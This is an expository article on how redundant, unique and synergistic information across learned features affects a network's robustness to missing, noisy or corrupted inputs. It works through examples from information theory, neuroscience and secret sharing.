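# Redundancy across learned features and robustness to missing or noisy inputs

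## Features, mutual information and the ways a feature can fail

A neural network turns its input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers, and a later part of the network computes a prediction from that list. Each number is a *feature*. It might be the activation of one artificial neuron, meaning the value that the neuron passes on to the next layer. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what each feature responds to, and several features often end up providing the same information about the right answer. This overlap is called *redundancy*. It matters for robustness because a prediction based on overlapping features may be more likely to survive a broken sensor or a failed neuron than one that depends on an exact combination of features.

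A burglar alarm, for example, might have a camera, a microphone and a contact on the door. A circuit behind each sensor reduces its signal to one number, and a classifier takes the three numbers and outputs "someone came in" or "nobody did". The three numbers are the features B_1, B_2 and B_3. B denotes all of them together, and B_S denotes those in a subset S. The *target*, Y, is whether someone really came in, and the classifier is the *decoder*, which predicts the target from the features. In a deep network, the analyst can choose any hidden layer as B, and everything after it is then the decoder.

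### Information in bits

*Entropy* measures how uncertain Y is before anyone looks at the features. It is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the outcome that occurs. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has 0. The conditional entropy H(Y|B) is the average uncertainty that remains once B is in view, and *mutual information* is the difference:

I(Y;B) = H(Y) − H(Y|B)

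Let Y be a fair coin toss. A feature that copies Y carries 1 bit of information about Y, and a second, unrelated coin toss carries 0. A copy that is wrong 11% of the time carries only about half a bit.

*Conditional mutual information* is what one feature adds when another is already in view: I(Y;B_2|B_1) = H(Y|B_1) − H(Y|B_1,B_2). If B_1 and B_2 are both copies of the coin, B_2 is worth 1 bit alone and 0 bits after B_1. The *chain rule* adds such pieces up to the total:

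I(Y;B_1,B_2) = I(Y;B_1) + I(Y;B_2|B_1)

For the two copies this reads 1 = 1 + 0.

Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, give an example with three visual neurons that each either fire or stay silent. The neurons face a screen that shows one of four equally likely images: nothing, a short bar in the patch that neurons 1 and 2 both respond to, a short bar in neuron 3's patch, or a long bar across both patches. The images have 2 bits of entropy, and each neuron carries 1 bit because its response halves the possibilities. Together the three neurons carry only 2 bits, because neurons 1 and 2 carry the same one. By the chain rule, neuron 1 contributes 1 bit, neuron 2 then contributes nothing, and neuron 3 contributes the other bit.

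By the same rule, removing feature B_i loses I(Y;B_i|B_−i) bits of information about Y, where B_−i stands for all the other features. In the example, the loss is zero for neuron 1, zero for neuron 2 and 1 bit for neuron 3. No later computation on the remaining features can recover the lost bits, because it cannot add information about Y that those features do not contain.

An ordinary network is deterministic and its activations are continuous, so in principle two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations. Each layer's activations therefore identify the input perfectly, and the mutual information is the same whether the network has organized the information well or badly. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, avoided this problem by rounding every activation, with some randomness, to one of eight levels during both training and measurement.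 Adding noise to the activations also works. With either method, the measured number of bits depends on the rounding or noise as well as on the network.

### COPY, UNIQUE and XOR

Gutknecht and colleagues use three small systems as reference cases. Each has three binary features that together determine a target Y, which is a fair coin toss. The systems differ only in how the one bit of information about Y is distributed across the features.

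In **COPY**, every feature equals Y. The bit is *redundant information*, which means information about the target that more than one feature provides on its own. If any two features are missing, the third still gives Y.

In **UNIQUE**, B_1 equals Y, and B_2 and B_3 carry no information about Y. The bit that determines Y is *unique information*, meaning that only one feature carries it. Only the loss of B_1 affects predictions of Y, and it removes all the information about Y.

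In **XOR**, the features are three independent coin tosses and Y is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The features carry *synergistic information* about Y, meaning information that no single feature provides and that is available only from several features together. Losing any one of the three features destroys the whole bit. A staircase lamp with a switch at each end is a two-feature version, since a visitor can't tell from the position of one switch whether the lamp is on.

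These labels describe features in relation to a target, so changing the target can change the label. In the example of Wibral and colleagues, neurons 1 and 3 each carry one bit of unique information about which image is on the screen. When the target is instead a downstream neuron that fires when exactly one of those two fires, neither neuron alone carries any information about it, but together they carry one full bit.

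Most systems mix the three kinds, and mutual information alone cannot separate them. Two features yield three measurable amounts (the information in the first, in the second, and in both together), but there are four unknowns: one redundant part, two unique parts and one synergistic part. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, formalized these parts as *partial information decomposition*, which defines redundancy separately and obtains the other parts from it by subtraction. Researchers still dispute its measures for more than two features. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, report that there is no consensus on which properties a measure must have. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that with three or more features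 no measure can have all the properties on their list.

### Four kinds of failure

"Losing a feature" can mean several different things. Suppose a single feature copies a fair coin toss Y, and something goes wrong with one reading in five.

| Failure | What the decoder receives in the bad fifth | Information left |
|---|---|---|
| Known loss | a marker meaning "no reading" | 0.80 bit |
| Silent zero | 0, whatever the true value | 0.61 bit |
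| Random noise | a fresh coin toss | 0.53 bit |
| Chosen corruption | the opposite of the true value | 0.28 bit |

When losses are known, four in five readings arrive intact, and the fifth is missing but not misleading. If lost readings are silently replaced with 0, any 0 could be either a real reading or a lost one, though a 1 is still trustworthy. Noise makes both values uncertain. An adversary sends the wrong bit in every reading it corrupts, and for this feature no other corruption within the same budget leaves less information.

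The difference between the first two rows matters in practice because software often replaces a missing value with a number. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) distinguishes the best possible predictor that uses only the observed values from the best one that also uses the pattern of which values are missing. In *Imputation for prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) tested whether the pattern helps. They deleted 20% or 50% of the values in 19 data tables, filled them in by four methods of varying sophistication, and trained three kinds of model with and without extra columns marking the missing values. The markers improved predictions even though the values were deleted at random, so that a marker by itself held no information about the target. This is plausibly because the markers let the model distinguish measurements from filled-in values.

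Without a marker for missing values, it can be very hard to tell a missing value from a real one. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) points out that a zero in counts of gene activity in single cells may be a genuine measurement or a missing one.

Replacing missing inputs with zeros also shifts a network's output systematically. A neuron sums its weighted inputs, and a zero adds nothing to the sum. In *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?*, Yi, Lee and colleagues (2019) proved that in the simplest linear network the expected output is proportional to the share of inputs present. They also tested a network that predicts death in hospital from medical records, varying how many of a randomly chosen patient's examination results the network received. The predicted probability of death rose with the number of examinations. Their remedy is to scale up the remaining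 inputs when many are missing. They tested it on separate health-insurance records, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.912 to 0.928 for identifying diabetes, but only from 0.706 to 0.711 for cardiovascular disease.

*When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) borrows two terms from distributed computing to describe failures inside a network. A *crashed* neuron stops sending, and the rest of the network treats its output as 0, while a *Byzantine* neuron sends arbitrary values. In a network with one hidden layer whose activations lie between 0 and 1, a crash can change the output by at most the absolute value of that neuron's output weight. So if the intact network is accurate to within 0.01, the application tolerates an error of 0.05, and no output weight exceeds 0.01 in absolute value, any four neurons can crash safely. Byzantine neurons allow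 no such guarantee unless the size of their values is limited, because one huge value can dominate the sum no matter how many healthy neurons contribute. This result depends on the decoder being a plain weighted sum. A majority vote over many copies of a feature would tolerate one Byzantine copy, because voting limits each copy's influence.

Mutual information is also a poor guide to corruption chosen by an attacker. If the attacker inverts every reading instead of one in five, the feature again carries a full bit about Y, because a decoder built to expect the inversion could undo it, but the installed decoder gets every answer wrong.

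### Missing inputs and missing features

Suppose a burglar alarm has a circuit that computes a number from a camera's picture and sends it to a classifier. A burglar can defeat the camera by cutting the wire to the classifier, which removes an internal feature, or by covering the lens, which removes a raw input. When the lens is covered, the circuit still sends the classifier a number, but computes it from a black picture.

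In a large network, each input feeds many features, so a missing input disturbs all of them at once. In the example of Wibral and colleagues, neurons 1 and 2 are fully redundant, and either could fail without any loss of information. But both respond to the same patch of screen, so covering that patch with tape silences them both. Redundant features protect a network when one of those features fails, but to withstand a missing input, the network must receive the same information through more than one input. Le Morvan and Varoquaux, and Yi and colleagues, removed inputs, whereas El Mhamdi and Guerraoui considered failing neurons, so a result of one kind does not automatically carry over to the other.

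### Frozen and retrained decoders

Even when the surviving features hold all the information, the prediction can fail. Suppose B_1 in COPY becomes permanently 0. The other two features still equal Y, so a decoder that takes a majority vote of the three is always right. A decoder that learned to use only B_1 was also always right before the failure, but it is now wrong whenever Y is 1. Retraining would make it use B_2 and fully restore its accuracy. If nobody retrains it, it is a *frozen* decoder and does not benefit from the redundancy in the features.

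Gutknecht and colleagues turn this into an exact identity. They score a decoder by its log loss, the average of log₂(1/q), where q is the probability it assigned to the correct answer. When feature B_i fails for good, the log loss rises by

I(Y;B_i|B_−i) + decoder mismatch

The first term is the information lost, which no decoder can avoid. The mismatch is how much farther the decoder's probabilities are from the best possible ones after the failure than before it. If the decoder that looks only at B_1 assigns 99% probability to the value it finds there, the failure raises its log loss by about 3.3 bits. All of that increase is mismatch, because COPY has lost no information.

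The replacement value affects the two terms differently. An experimenter can disable a feature by setting it to zero, to its average, or to a random draw from its usual values. All three lose the same information about Y, because each substitute is independent of Y. A frozen decoder may respond to them quite differently, however. If a feature is normally close to 5, for example, the decoder never received a zero for it in training. Scaling up the surviving features can reduce this mismatch, but it cannot recover the lost information.

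Whether to judge a failure by the existing decoder or a new one depends on how much time there is after the failure. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui rule out retraining, arguing that a network in a flight-control system cannot stop to retrain when a neuron fails. Engineers who can take a machine out of service overnight may fit a new decoder to the remaining features, and for them the information lost is the better guide to how much the failure will reduce performance.

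## Why repeated evidence survives loss and noise

If the decoder always makes the best use of whatever features remain, a failure does harm only by removing information. In that case, repeated evidence protects against loss as long as the copies are not all lost at once, and against noise as long as they are not all wrong at once. A set of features can easily meet one condition and not the other.

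### Copies and loss

Suppose five features are exact copies of a fair bit Y. Each goes missing with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and the decoder can see which are missing. It has to guess Y only when all five are missing, which happens with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.002. On average, 0.998 bit of information about Y survives, compared with 0.7 bit for a single copy. Each additional copy multiplies the chance of total loss by 0.3, so with twelve copies that chance is below one in a million.

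All of this depends on the losses being independent. If the five features share a power supply that fails 5% of the time, the chance of total loss is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.002, or about 5.2%. Adding more copies on the same supply cannot bring it below 5%.

*Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Federici, Dutta and colleagues, 2020) defines one view of an object as redundant with respect to another when it adds no information about the target beyond what the other provides. A coin toss unrelated to the target also meets this definition, but it is no use as a backup, because a backup has to carry the information about the target itself.

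### Independent errors

Now suppose every feature arrives, but each matches Y only 80% of the time, with independent errors. The decoder takes a majority vote. With three features, the vote is right if all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), for a total of 89.6%. With five, the chances of five, four and three correct features are 0.3277, 0.4096 and 0.2048, which add up to 94.2%.

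| Features | Vote correct (ties broken by a coin) | Information about Y | Added by the last feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 0.278 bit | 0.278 bit |
| 2 | 80.0% | 0.461 bit | 0.182 bit |
| 3 | 89.6% | 0.594 bit | 0.133 bit |
| 4 | 89.6% | 0.691 bit | 0.097 bit |
| 5 | 94.2% | 0.764 bit | 0.073 bit |

The second feature adds information about how reliable the vote is, but it does not make the vote more accurate. When the two features agree, they are right 94% of the time, and when they disagree, the decoder's choice is no better than a guess. Voting works because random errors rarely make most of the features wrong at once. It does not protect against an adversary who can choose three features and invert them.

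### Shared errors

Suppose instead that the five features are exact copies of a single reading that matches Y 80% of the time. They always agree, so the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as one copy. They still protect well against loss, since accuracy drops only to 79.9% if each copy goes missing with probability 0.3.

In most real cases, features share some of their errors but not all. Suppose a burglar alarm uses five features computed from one camera's picture, and the picture gives the right answer 90% of the time. Each feature matches the picture's answer 87.5% of the time, with independent errors, so each feature alone is right 80% of the time (0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125). A majority vote of three features is right only 86.6% of the time, and a vote of all five only 88.7%. Even a thousand such features would be right only about 90% of the time, because their vote would almost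 always match the picture's answer, including when the picture is wrong.

This limit applies to any deterministic network. All its features are computed from the same input, so I(Y;B) can't exceed the information that the input contains about Y. Some near-copies in wide networks have activations that differ by independent fluctuations. Averaging these neurons reduces the fluctuations, but it can't recover information lost when a photograph is blurred.

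### How correlated noise caps the gain

Neuroscientists have found this problem in the brain. Single neurons can be about as sensitive to subtle changes in a stimulus as a trained observer, even though an observer who averages over many neurons should do much better than any one of them. In *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) recorded pairs of neurons simultaneously during repeated presentations of the same stimuli. The correlation between the spike counts of a pair averaged only 0.12, but according to their theoretical analysis, even a correlation this weak can substantially limit the benefit of averaging over many neurons.

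The simplest version of the calculation takes n neurons that all respond to the stimulus in the same way. Each has noise of variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding neurons shrinks the second term but does not change ρ. At ρ = 0.12, a hundred neurons reduce noise as much as about 7.8 independent ones would, and adding more can raise that number only to 8.3.

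Correlated noise can make a stimulus harder or easier to decode. Suppose two neurons have noise of variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and a small change in the stimulus shifts each mean response by one unit. The usual measure of how well the stimulus can be decoded is *linear Fisher information*, which is one divided by the mean squared error of the best linear decoder. Without the correlation, it would be 2. If both responses increase, the correlation lowers it to 1.33 because the shared noise looks like a change in the stimulus. If one response increases and the other decreases, the correlation raises it to 4 because the decoder can subtract one response from the other and cancel much of the noise. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* identifies the relative sign of signal and noise correlations as the main factor in whether correlations help or hurt.

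Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, identified the noise that does impose a cap. They named it *differential correlations*: fluctuations that move the whole population in exactly the direction in which a small change in the stimulus would move it. No decoder can tell such a fluctuation from a real change. If I_0 is the information the population would have without this noise, and ε is the noise's variance, then the information is

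I = I_0 / (1 + ε I_0)

which never exceeds 1/ε. With ε = 0.01 and one unit of information per neuron, 100 neurons give 50 units, 1,000 give 91, and no population gives more than 100. The pool of identical neurons is the special case with ε = ρσ². In a population with varied responses, a decoder can often subtract a fluctuation common to all the neurons, and then it sets no limit. Reducing correlations therefore need not add any information, and the harmful ones may be small and hard to find beneath the rest.

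A likely source of redundancy is a bottleneck earlier in the pathway. Cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population, and *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains that they inherit its noise along with its signal. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* adds that the expanded code is then highly redundant, since the brain cannot have more information than it receives.

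Researchers disagree about whether real recordings show the cap. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* examined how information grew with the number of neurons, using hundreds of neurons in the primary visual cortex of awake mice, and reported signatures of limiting correlations. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, analysed recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice and concluded that the information keeps growing. In one mouse it grew roughly as the square root of the number of neurons, so doubling the population added about 43%. They also point out that a saturating formula can fit a finite recording well even when no limit exists, which weakens the earlier inference. But their own conclusion extrapolates fitted power laws to populations larger than any they recorded,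 and they accept that the information available in the retina is still a limit. On either account, shared noise makes each extra neuron add much less information than an independent one would.

### Equally redundant and unequally robust

Noisy features may pick up more noise at the next stage, and the amount of redundancy among them does not determine how much information survives. *Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits* (Zylberberg, Pouget and colleagues, 2016) compares two model populations of 100 neurons with the same average responses, nearly the same variability in each neuron and the same total information, but different patterns of correlation. Both populations were redundant, in the sense that removing the correlations would have raised the information, by about the same amount in each. Yet adding independent noise to every neuron made one population lose far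 more information than the other.

For example, suppose the response is two-dimensional and a change in the stimulus shifts its average by one unit. In the robust population, the noise along the direction of the shift has variance 1, so the information is 1. Adding noise of variance 1 in every direction halves the information.

In the fragile population, the noise has variance 100 in one direction and 0.1 in the perpendicular direction. Nine tenths of the shift's squared length lies in the noisy direction and one tenth in the quiet one. The information is 0.9/100 + 0.1/0.1, again about 1, and nearly all of it comes from the quiet direction. The same extra noise raises the variance in that direction from 0.1 to 1.1, so the total information falls to 0.9/101 + 0.1/1.1, or about 0.10.

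In the experiment, the population with differential correlations was the robust one. Differential correlations limit how much information a population can hold, but that information already withstands noise in the signal's direction, so adding a little more noise makes less difference. Zylberberg and colleagues concluded that redundancy is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness to added noise.

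### What a random subset is sure to keep

Features that are *conditionally independent given the target* Y provide no further information about one another once Y is known. If all but k of m such features are lost at random, the remaining k keep, on average, at least k/m of the total information about Y.

The proof starts from a result of Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, who were choosing which sensors to read in a building. Write the subset information as

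I(Y;B_S) = H(B_S) − H(B_S|Y)

Under conditional independence, H(B_S|Y) is just the sum of the single terms H(B_i|Y). Adding feature B_i to the subset therefore adds

H(B_i|B_S) − H(B_i|Y)

Only the first term depends on the subset, and it cannot increase as the subset grows, because seeing more features never increases the average uncertainty about B_i. So a feature adds at least as much to a small subset as to a larger one that contains the small subset. A quantity with these diminishing returns is called *submodular*, and the last column of the voting table is an example.

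The last step in proving the k/m guarantee is to add the features one at a time in random order. The feature in position j + 1 would have added at least as much information one place earlier, with one fewer feature before it. Since every feature is equally likely to be in either position, the average gain at position j is at least the average gain at position j + 1. The average gains therefore never increase along the order, and by the chain rule all m of them sum to I(Y;B). The first k features, which form a random subset of size k, must then contribute at least k/m of the total on average.

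If each feature instead survives independently with probability 0.7, the same argument guarantees an average of at least 70%. The five features in the voting table keep 82% because they repeat evidence. If Y were five separate bits with one feature for each, the average would be exactly 70%.

The guarantee covers only the average subset, and losing particular features can be much worse. UNIQUE satisfies the condition if its two uninformative features are independent coin tosses. A random pair of its three features then keeps two thirds of a bit on average, but each specific pair keeps either the whole bit or none of it.

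The guarantee also does not carry over from information to accuracy. Suppose Y is 1 in nine cases out of ten, and two features each match it 80% of the time, with independent errors. A decoder without features always answers 1 and is right 90% of the time. A single feature that reads 0 is too weak to change that answer, so accuracy stays at 90%. Two features that both read 0 change it, and accuracy rises to 92.8%. Keeping half the features therefore preserves none of the gain. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) proves that the value of information for decisions is not submodular even when the features are conditionally independent, because it may take several observations to justify changing the decision.

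Conditional independence is sufficient for this guarantee but not necessary. Exact copies of one noisy reading violate it because they share the same errors, yet any one copy keeps all the information in the set. Conditional independence is also violated when the target is the XOR of the features, and the guarantee then fails because a single feature carries no information about the target.

### What repetition costs

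Five binary features could hold five bits, and five copies of one bit hold one. In general

H(B) = sum of H(B_i) − TC(B)

where TC, the *total correlation*, measures how far the features are from being independent of one another. For the five copies this reads 1 = 5 − 4. Since I(Y;B) cannot exceed H(B), every bit of total correlation takes a bit off the most that the features could convey.

Whether redundancy is worth the storage capacity it uses depends on what counts as success. For example, twelve binary features, each lost with probability 0.3, can store some number of independent bits, with an equal number of copies of each.

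| Bits stored | Copies of each | Bits that survive on average | Chance that every bit survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 8.40 | 1.4% |
| 6 | 2 | 5.46 | 57% |
| 4 | 3 | 3.89 | 90% |
| 3 | 4 | 2.98 | 98% |
| 2 | 6 | 2.00 | 99.9% |

Storing twelve different bits is best when each surviving bit is useful by itself. Repetition helps when a message is useless unless it is complete. The expected number of usable bits is then the number of different bits times the chance that all of them survive, which peaks at 3.6 with three copies of each of four bits.

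Noise also affects how much redundancy is useful. *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems* (Linsker, 1988) studies model neurons that each output a weighted sum of their inputs plus independent noise. Its *infomax* principle selects the weights that maximise the mutual information between inputs and outputs. For Gaussian signals, this information is ½ log det(Q/σ²), where Q is the outputs' covariance matrix and σ² is the noise variance.

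Two inputs and two neurons are enough to see the effect. Let each input have variance 1, let their correlation be 0.5, and fix the sum of each neuron's squared weights at 1. The neurons could be different, each passing on one input, or identical, both adding the two inputs together. With noise variance N, the determinants are

different: 1 + 2/N + 0.75/N²

identical: 1 + 3/N

At a noise level of N = 0.1, different neurons convey 3.29 bits and identical ones 2.48. At N = 2, identical neurons convey more, with 0.66 bits compared with 0.56 for different ones. Identical neurons both measure what the inputs have in common, which is the strongest signal available. When noise is low, the second measurement adds almost no information, so it is more useful to measure the difference between the inputs.

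Linsker's general solution also allows intermediate amounts of overlap between the two sets of weights. Here the overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) is 2N/3, so the neurons are different at zero noise and become identical at N = 1.5. In a simulation with 32 inputs and 32 neurons, he raised the noise from 0.001 to 20 and found that neighbouring neurons responded to increasingly overlapping stretches of the input.

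High noise alone does not make redundancy the better choice. If the two inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, neurons that respond differently preserve more information at every noise level. The noise must also be independent across neurons, or a second measurement would repeat the first one's error. And infomax preserves information about the whole input, much of which may be irrelevant to a particular target Y.

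### The claim that intermediate redundancy is best

Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, argue that a learning system's error is lowest at an intermediate level of redundancy. They call the argument a "sandwich" because it places the error between two curves, one for the capacity that redundancy uses up and one for the robustness it provides.

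Redundancy limits how much information features can carry about the target. If the entropies of the individual features sum to at most C bits and their total correlation is R, the features carry at most C − R bits about the target. This limit forces errors only when C − R is less than the task requires. Naming one of 100 equally likely classes takes 6.6 bits, so a network with thousands of features can be highly redundant and still carry enough information.

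Bi and colleagues assert, without deriving it, that a little redundancy always reduces error when there is noise or loss, and they appeal to error-correcting codes for support. Total correlation does not guarantee this, because it measures how features depend on one another and ignores the target. Five copies of an irrelevant coin toss have four bits of total correlation but protect no information about the target. Copying one noisy reading five times also doesn't reduce its noise.

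The proof fails where it combines the capacity and robustness arguments. The capacity argument gives a lower bound on the error and the robustness argument gives an upper bound, but the theorem assumes the reverse. Neither arrangement implies that the error is lowest at an intermediate amount of redundancy. Suppose the error rises in a straight line from 20% at zero redundancy to 50% at the maximum. This is consistent with a lower bound that rises from 0 to 40% and an upper bound that falls from 60% to 50%. It is also consistent with the theorem's arrangement, with a lower bound that falls from 10% to 0 and an upper bound that rises from 60% to 70%. In both cases, the error is lowest with no redundancy. The proof derives its minimum by inferring the slope of the error from the slopes of the bounds, but the bounds don't determine that slope. A second theorem in the paper assumes that the error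 first falls and then rises.

Bi and colleagues trained a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by reconstructing hidden patches of images, with four strengths of a penalty on redundancy. They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its features to sort small photographs into 100 classes. In this experiment, they scored redundancy from 0 to nearly 1, with higher scores when the features vary in fewer directions.

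| Penalty weight | Measured redundancy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 35.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.96 | 36.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 41.4% |
| 500 | 0.19 | 39.6% |

Accuracy is highest at the middle level of redundancy, but the four settings cover only three levels. Only one setting has lower redundancy than the peak, and its accuracy is 1.8 percentage points lower. The penalty at that setting was 50,000 times stronger than at the peak, and the network reconstructed images somewhat worse, so low redundancy may not have caused the drop. The classifier received every feature intact, so the accuracies do not show which of the four networks would best withstand losing features.

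## How XOR-style interactions make information disappear

Repeating a feature protects a prediction because each copy is useful by itself. When the target depends on how features combine, a feature may be useless by itself, and losing any one of them can leave no information about the target. In the smallest example, B_1 and B_2 are independent fair coin tosses, and the target Y is 1 when they differ.

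| B_1 | B_2 | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely. If B_1 is 0, only the first two rows remain possible, and Y is 0 in one and 1 in the other, so Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same holds for every value of either feature, so each feature alone carries 0 bits about Y. Together, the two features identify the row and carry 1 bit about Y. The chain rule gives 1 = 0 + 1 here, whereas it gave 1 = 1 + 0 for two copies. *Information theoretic learning of robust deep representations* (Pinchaud, 2019) uses this example to argue for training features that are informative in small subsets.

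Each coin alone gives zero information about Y because the coins are fair. If B_2 is 1 only one time in ten, Y equals B_1 nine times out of ten, and B_1 alone gives 0.53 bit of information about Y. When features are unbalanced, some information about the result of their interaction can therefore remain after one of them fails.

### Parity under loss and noise

Let Y be the parity of k fair coin tosses, with each toss recorded as one feature. If any feature is missing, the others give no information about Y. When each feature survives independently with probability q, all k survive with probability q^k. For q = 0.7 and k = 5, that is 17%. If the five features were instead copies of Y, at least one would survive with probability 99.8%. Dropout hides random features during training, so the features in a large interaction are seldom all present at once.

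Noise has a similar effect. Suppose each bit flips independently with probability e. The parity of the received bits is wrong when an odd number of them have flipped. To find how often that happens, give each bit a score of +1 if it is intact and −1 if it has flipped. The average score of one bit is 1 − 2e. The product of all k scores is +1 when the parity is right and −1 when it is wrong, and because the flips are independent, its average is (1 − 2e)^k. So

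probability of a wrong parity = (1 − (1 − 2e)^k) / 2

| Bits in the parity | All survive (q = 0.7) | Parity right (e = 0.1) | Information left (e = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% | 0.53 bit |
| 2 | 49% | 82% | 0.32 bit |
| 3 | 34% | 76% | 0.20 bit |
| 5 | 17% | 66% | 0.08 bit |
| 10 | 3% | 55% | 0.01 bit |

If each bit is independently wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote of five copies is right 99.1% of the time, because the correct copies usually outvote the wrong ones. In a parity, however, one wrong bit reverses the answer. Once the parity is only slightly more accurate than chance, each additional bit multiplies the remaining information by about (1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate per bit, or 0.64 here.

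### Information against subset size

The three reference systems COPY, UNIQUE and XOR hold the same bit but differ in how quickly it becomes available as features are added. The table gives the average of I(Y;B_S) over all subsets of each size.

| Features in the subset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| UNIQUE | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

UNIQUE follows the straight line k/m. For features that are conditionally independent given the target, that line is the least a random subset can keep on average. For features that are independent of one another, as in XOR, it is the most. The proof is nearly the same. If the features are independent, B_i adds

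I(Y;B_i|B_S) = H(B_i) − H(B_i|Y,B_S)

to the subset S. The first term is the same for every subset, and the second cannot increase as the subset grows. A feature therefore adds at least as much to a larger subset as to a smaller one inside it, which turns the earlier minimum of k/m into a maximum. UNIQUE meets both conditions and has to lie on the line.

The first step of each row is the information an average feature carries alone, and the last step is the information lost when an average feature is missing. With two features, these are the only steps, so they must add up to the total, and any information that single features don't carry is lost when either one fails. With three features, there is a middle step that can contain all the information, in which case no feature is informative alone and losing any one of them loses nothing.

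### XOR in the task and XOR in the representation

Suppose the task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. One photograph alone usually gives no information about the answer. If the second is missing, no architecture, training objective or amount of data can recover the answer from the first, because every feature computed from it also contains no information about the answer.

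Inside the network, however, a layer can compute the XOR and later layers can repeat the result. Suppose the inputs X_1 and X_2 are two fair coin tosses and Y is their XOR. One hidden neuron fires when X_1 is 1 and X_2 is 0, and a second fires when X_1 is 0 and X_2 is 1. Y is 1 when either neuron fires, and three neurons in the next layer each receive the value of Y.

| Layer taken as the features | Information in one neuron or input | Lost when one fails |
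|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Two hidden neurons | 0.31 bit | 0.69 bit |
| Three copies of the answer | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The first hidden neuron alone carries some information about Y, because Y is always 1 when the neuron fires but only a third of the time when it doesn't fire.

Training can therefore make the last layer as redundant as its size allows, and the network will then withstand failures in that layer. But if X_2 is stuck at 0, the second hidden neuron never fires, and all three copies output the same value, X_1, which is correct half the time.

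Deeper layers of ordinary image classifiers may also hold less information in interactions and more in redundant copies. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, Gutknecht and colleagues found that information about the label was more redundant across neurons in two deeper layers than in an earlier layer of the same size.

### Synergy that survives a loss

Synergistic information is not always fragile, as an example with three features shows. Let Y be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let a be a random number drawn from the same three values, independently of Y. The features are a, Y + a and Y + 2a, each taken modulo 3 (the remainder after division by 3).

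| | a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Y = 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 2 |
| Y = 2 | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |

Within each row, every feature takes each of its three values exactly once, so one feature alone carries no information about Y. But any two features identify the cell. Modulo 3, Y equals the second feature minus the first, the third minus twice the first, and twice the second minus the third. For example, if Y = 2 and a = 1, the features are 1, 0 and 1. If the first is missing, the other two give 2 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is 2 modulo 3.

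Y has log₂3, or about 1.58, bits of entropy. All of the information about Y is synergistic, in the sense that no single feature provides any of it. Any two features carry all 1.58 bits, the same as all three, so losing any one feature is harmless. The argument about independent features doesn't apply because the third feature is always the sum of the first two, even though any two of them are independent.

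This is a small case of *secret sharing*, a technique for splitting a secret among several people so that only certain groups can reconstruct it. *Decision Problems in Information Theory* (2020) credits Shamir and Blakley with independently introducing it. In *Secret Sharing and Shared Information* (Rauh, 2017), a scheme is *perfect* if every other group learns nothing about the secret. Rauh shows that under Williams and Beer's axioms, the information in a perfect scheme falls into a single term of the decomposition, determined by which groups can reconstruct the secret. COPY and the XOR of three bits are also perfect schemes, so the three systems differ only in how many features a reader needs to recover the secret.

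| Features needed | Example | Chance the information survives (q = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| any 1 of 3 | COPY | 97% |
| any 2 of 3 | a, Y + a, Y + 2a | 78% |
| all 3 | XOR | 34% |

A single feature that equals Y survives 70% of the time. The two-out-of-three scheme preserves Y more often, even though none of its features is informative alone.

Larger schemes can be even safer. Shamir's method makes Y the constant term of a random polynomial and uses the polynomial's values at n points as the features, with all arithmetic modulo a prime larger than n. If the polynomial has t coefficients, any t values determine it, and fewer than t give no information about Y. With ten features, any five of which are enough, Y can be recovered 95% of the time at q = 0.7, compared with 3% for a parity of ten bits.

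In Rauh's own two-out-of-three example, each person has to hold two bits to share a one-bit secret. The modulo-3 version needs features no larger than the target, but it still uses some capacity for the random number. An *erasure code*, which protects data against missing pieces, replaces the random number a with a second message. The same three features then store two messages, and any two features recover both. Plain copying would need four features to withstand one loss. Error-correcting codes such as the Hamming code also use parity relations to protect data.

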